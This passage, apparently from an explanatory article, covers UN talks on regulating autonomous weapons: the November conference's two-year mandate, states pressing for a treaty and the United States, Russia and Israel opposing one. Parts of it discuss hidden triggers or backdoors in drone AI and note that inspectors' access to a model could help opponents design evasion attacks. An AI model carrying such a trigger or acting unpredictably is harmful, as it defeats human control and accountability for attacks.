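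According to unconfirmed reports, the experts removed predictability, reliability and traceability from the text. If so, they removed the terms most relevant to a hidden trigger and to any investigation of it. A state could still impose these requirements on itself, but other states would have less reason to expect it to.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and finished early the next morning. It gave the government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. A binding treaty remains possible, but nobody has promised one.

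About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations before the conference. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Supporters also argue that machines can't make the judgements the law requires, that it may be unclear who answers for an unlawful attack, and that voluntary limits will be harder to introduce once armies depend on these weapons. The ICRC pointed to broader support in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where in October 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

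The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. They have long argued that the existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary or premature. American officials also say that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more precise, and they don't want to give up an advantage that an opponent might keep. Supporters of a treaty accept that the existing law applies, but the two sides disagree about whether its general rules are specific enough for a weapon whose user may not know exactly what it will attack, or when.

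Backdoors strengthen the case for more specific rules but make those rules harder to enforce. A government could honestly declare that its drones complied with the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons and be wrong. Foreign inspectors would need access to the model to check, and that access could help an opponent design evasion attacks or find the trigger. States would find it easier to accept a duty to test each new version, keep its training records and investigate unexplained attacks, because each state could do this at home.

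Even such a modest duty may come late. The experts have until 2028 to finish, and governments would then have to adopt and ratify any binding protocol. That would be well after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work.
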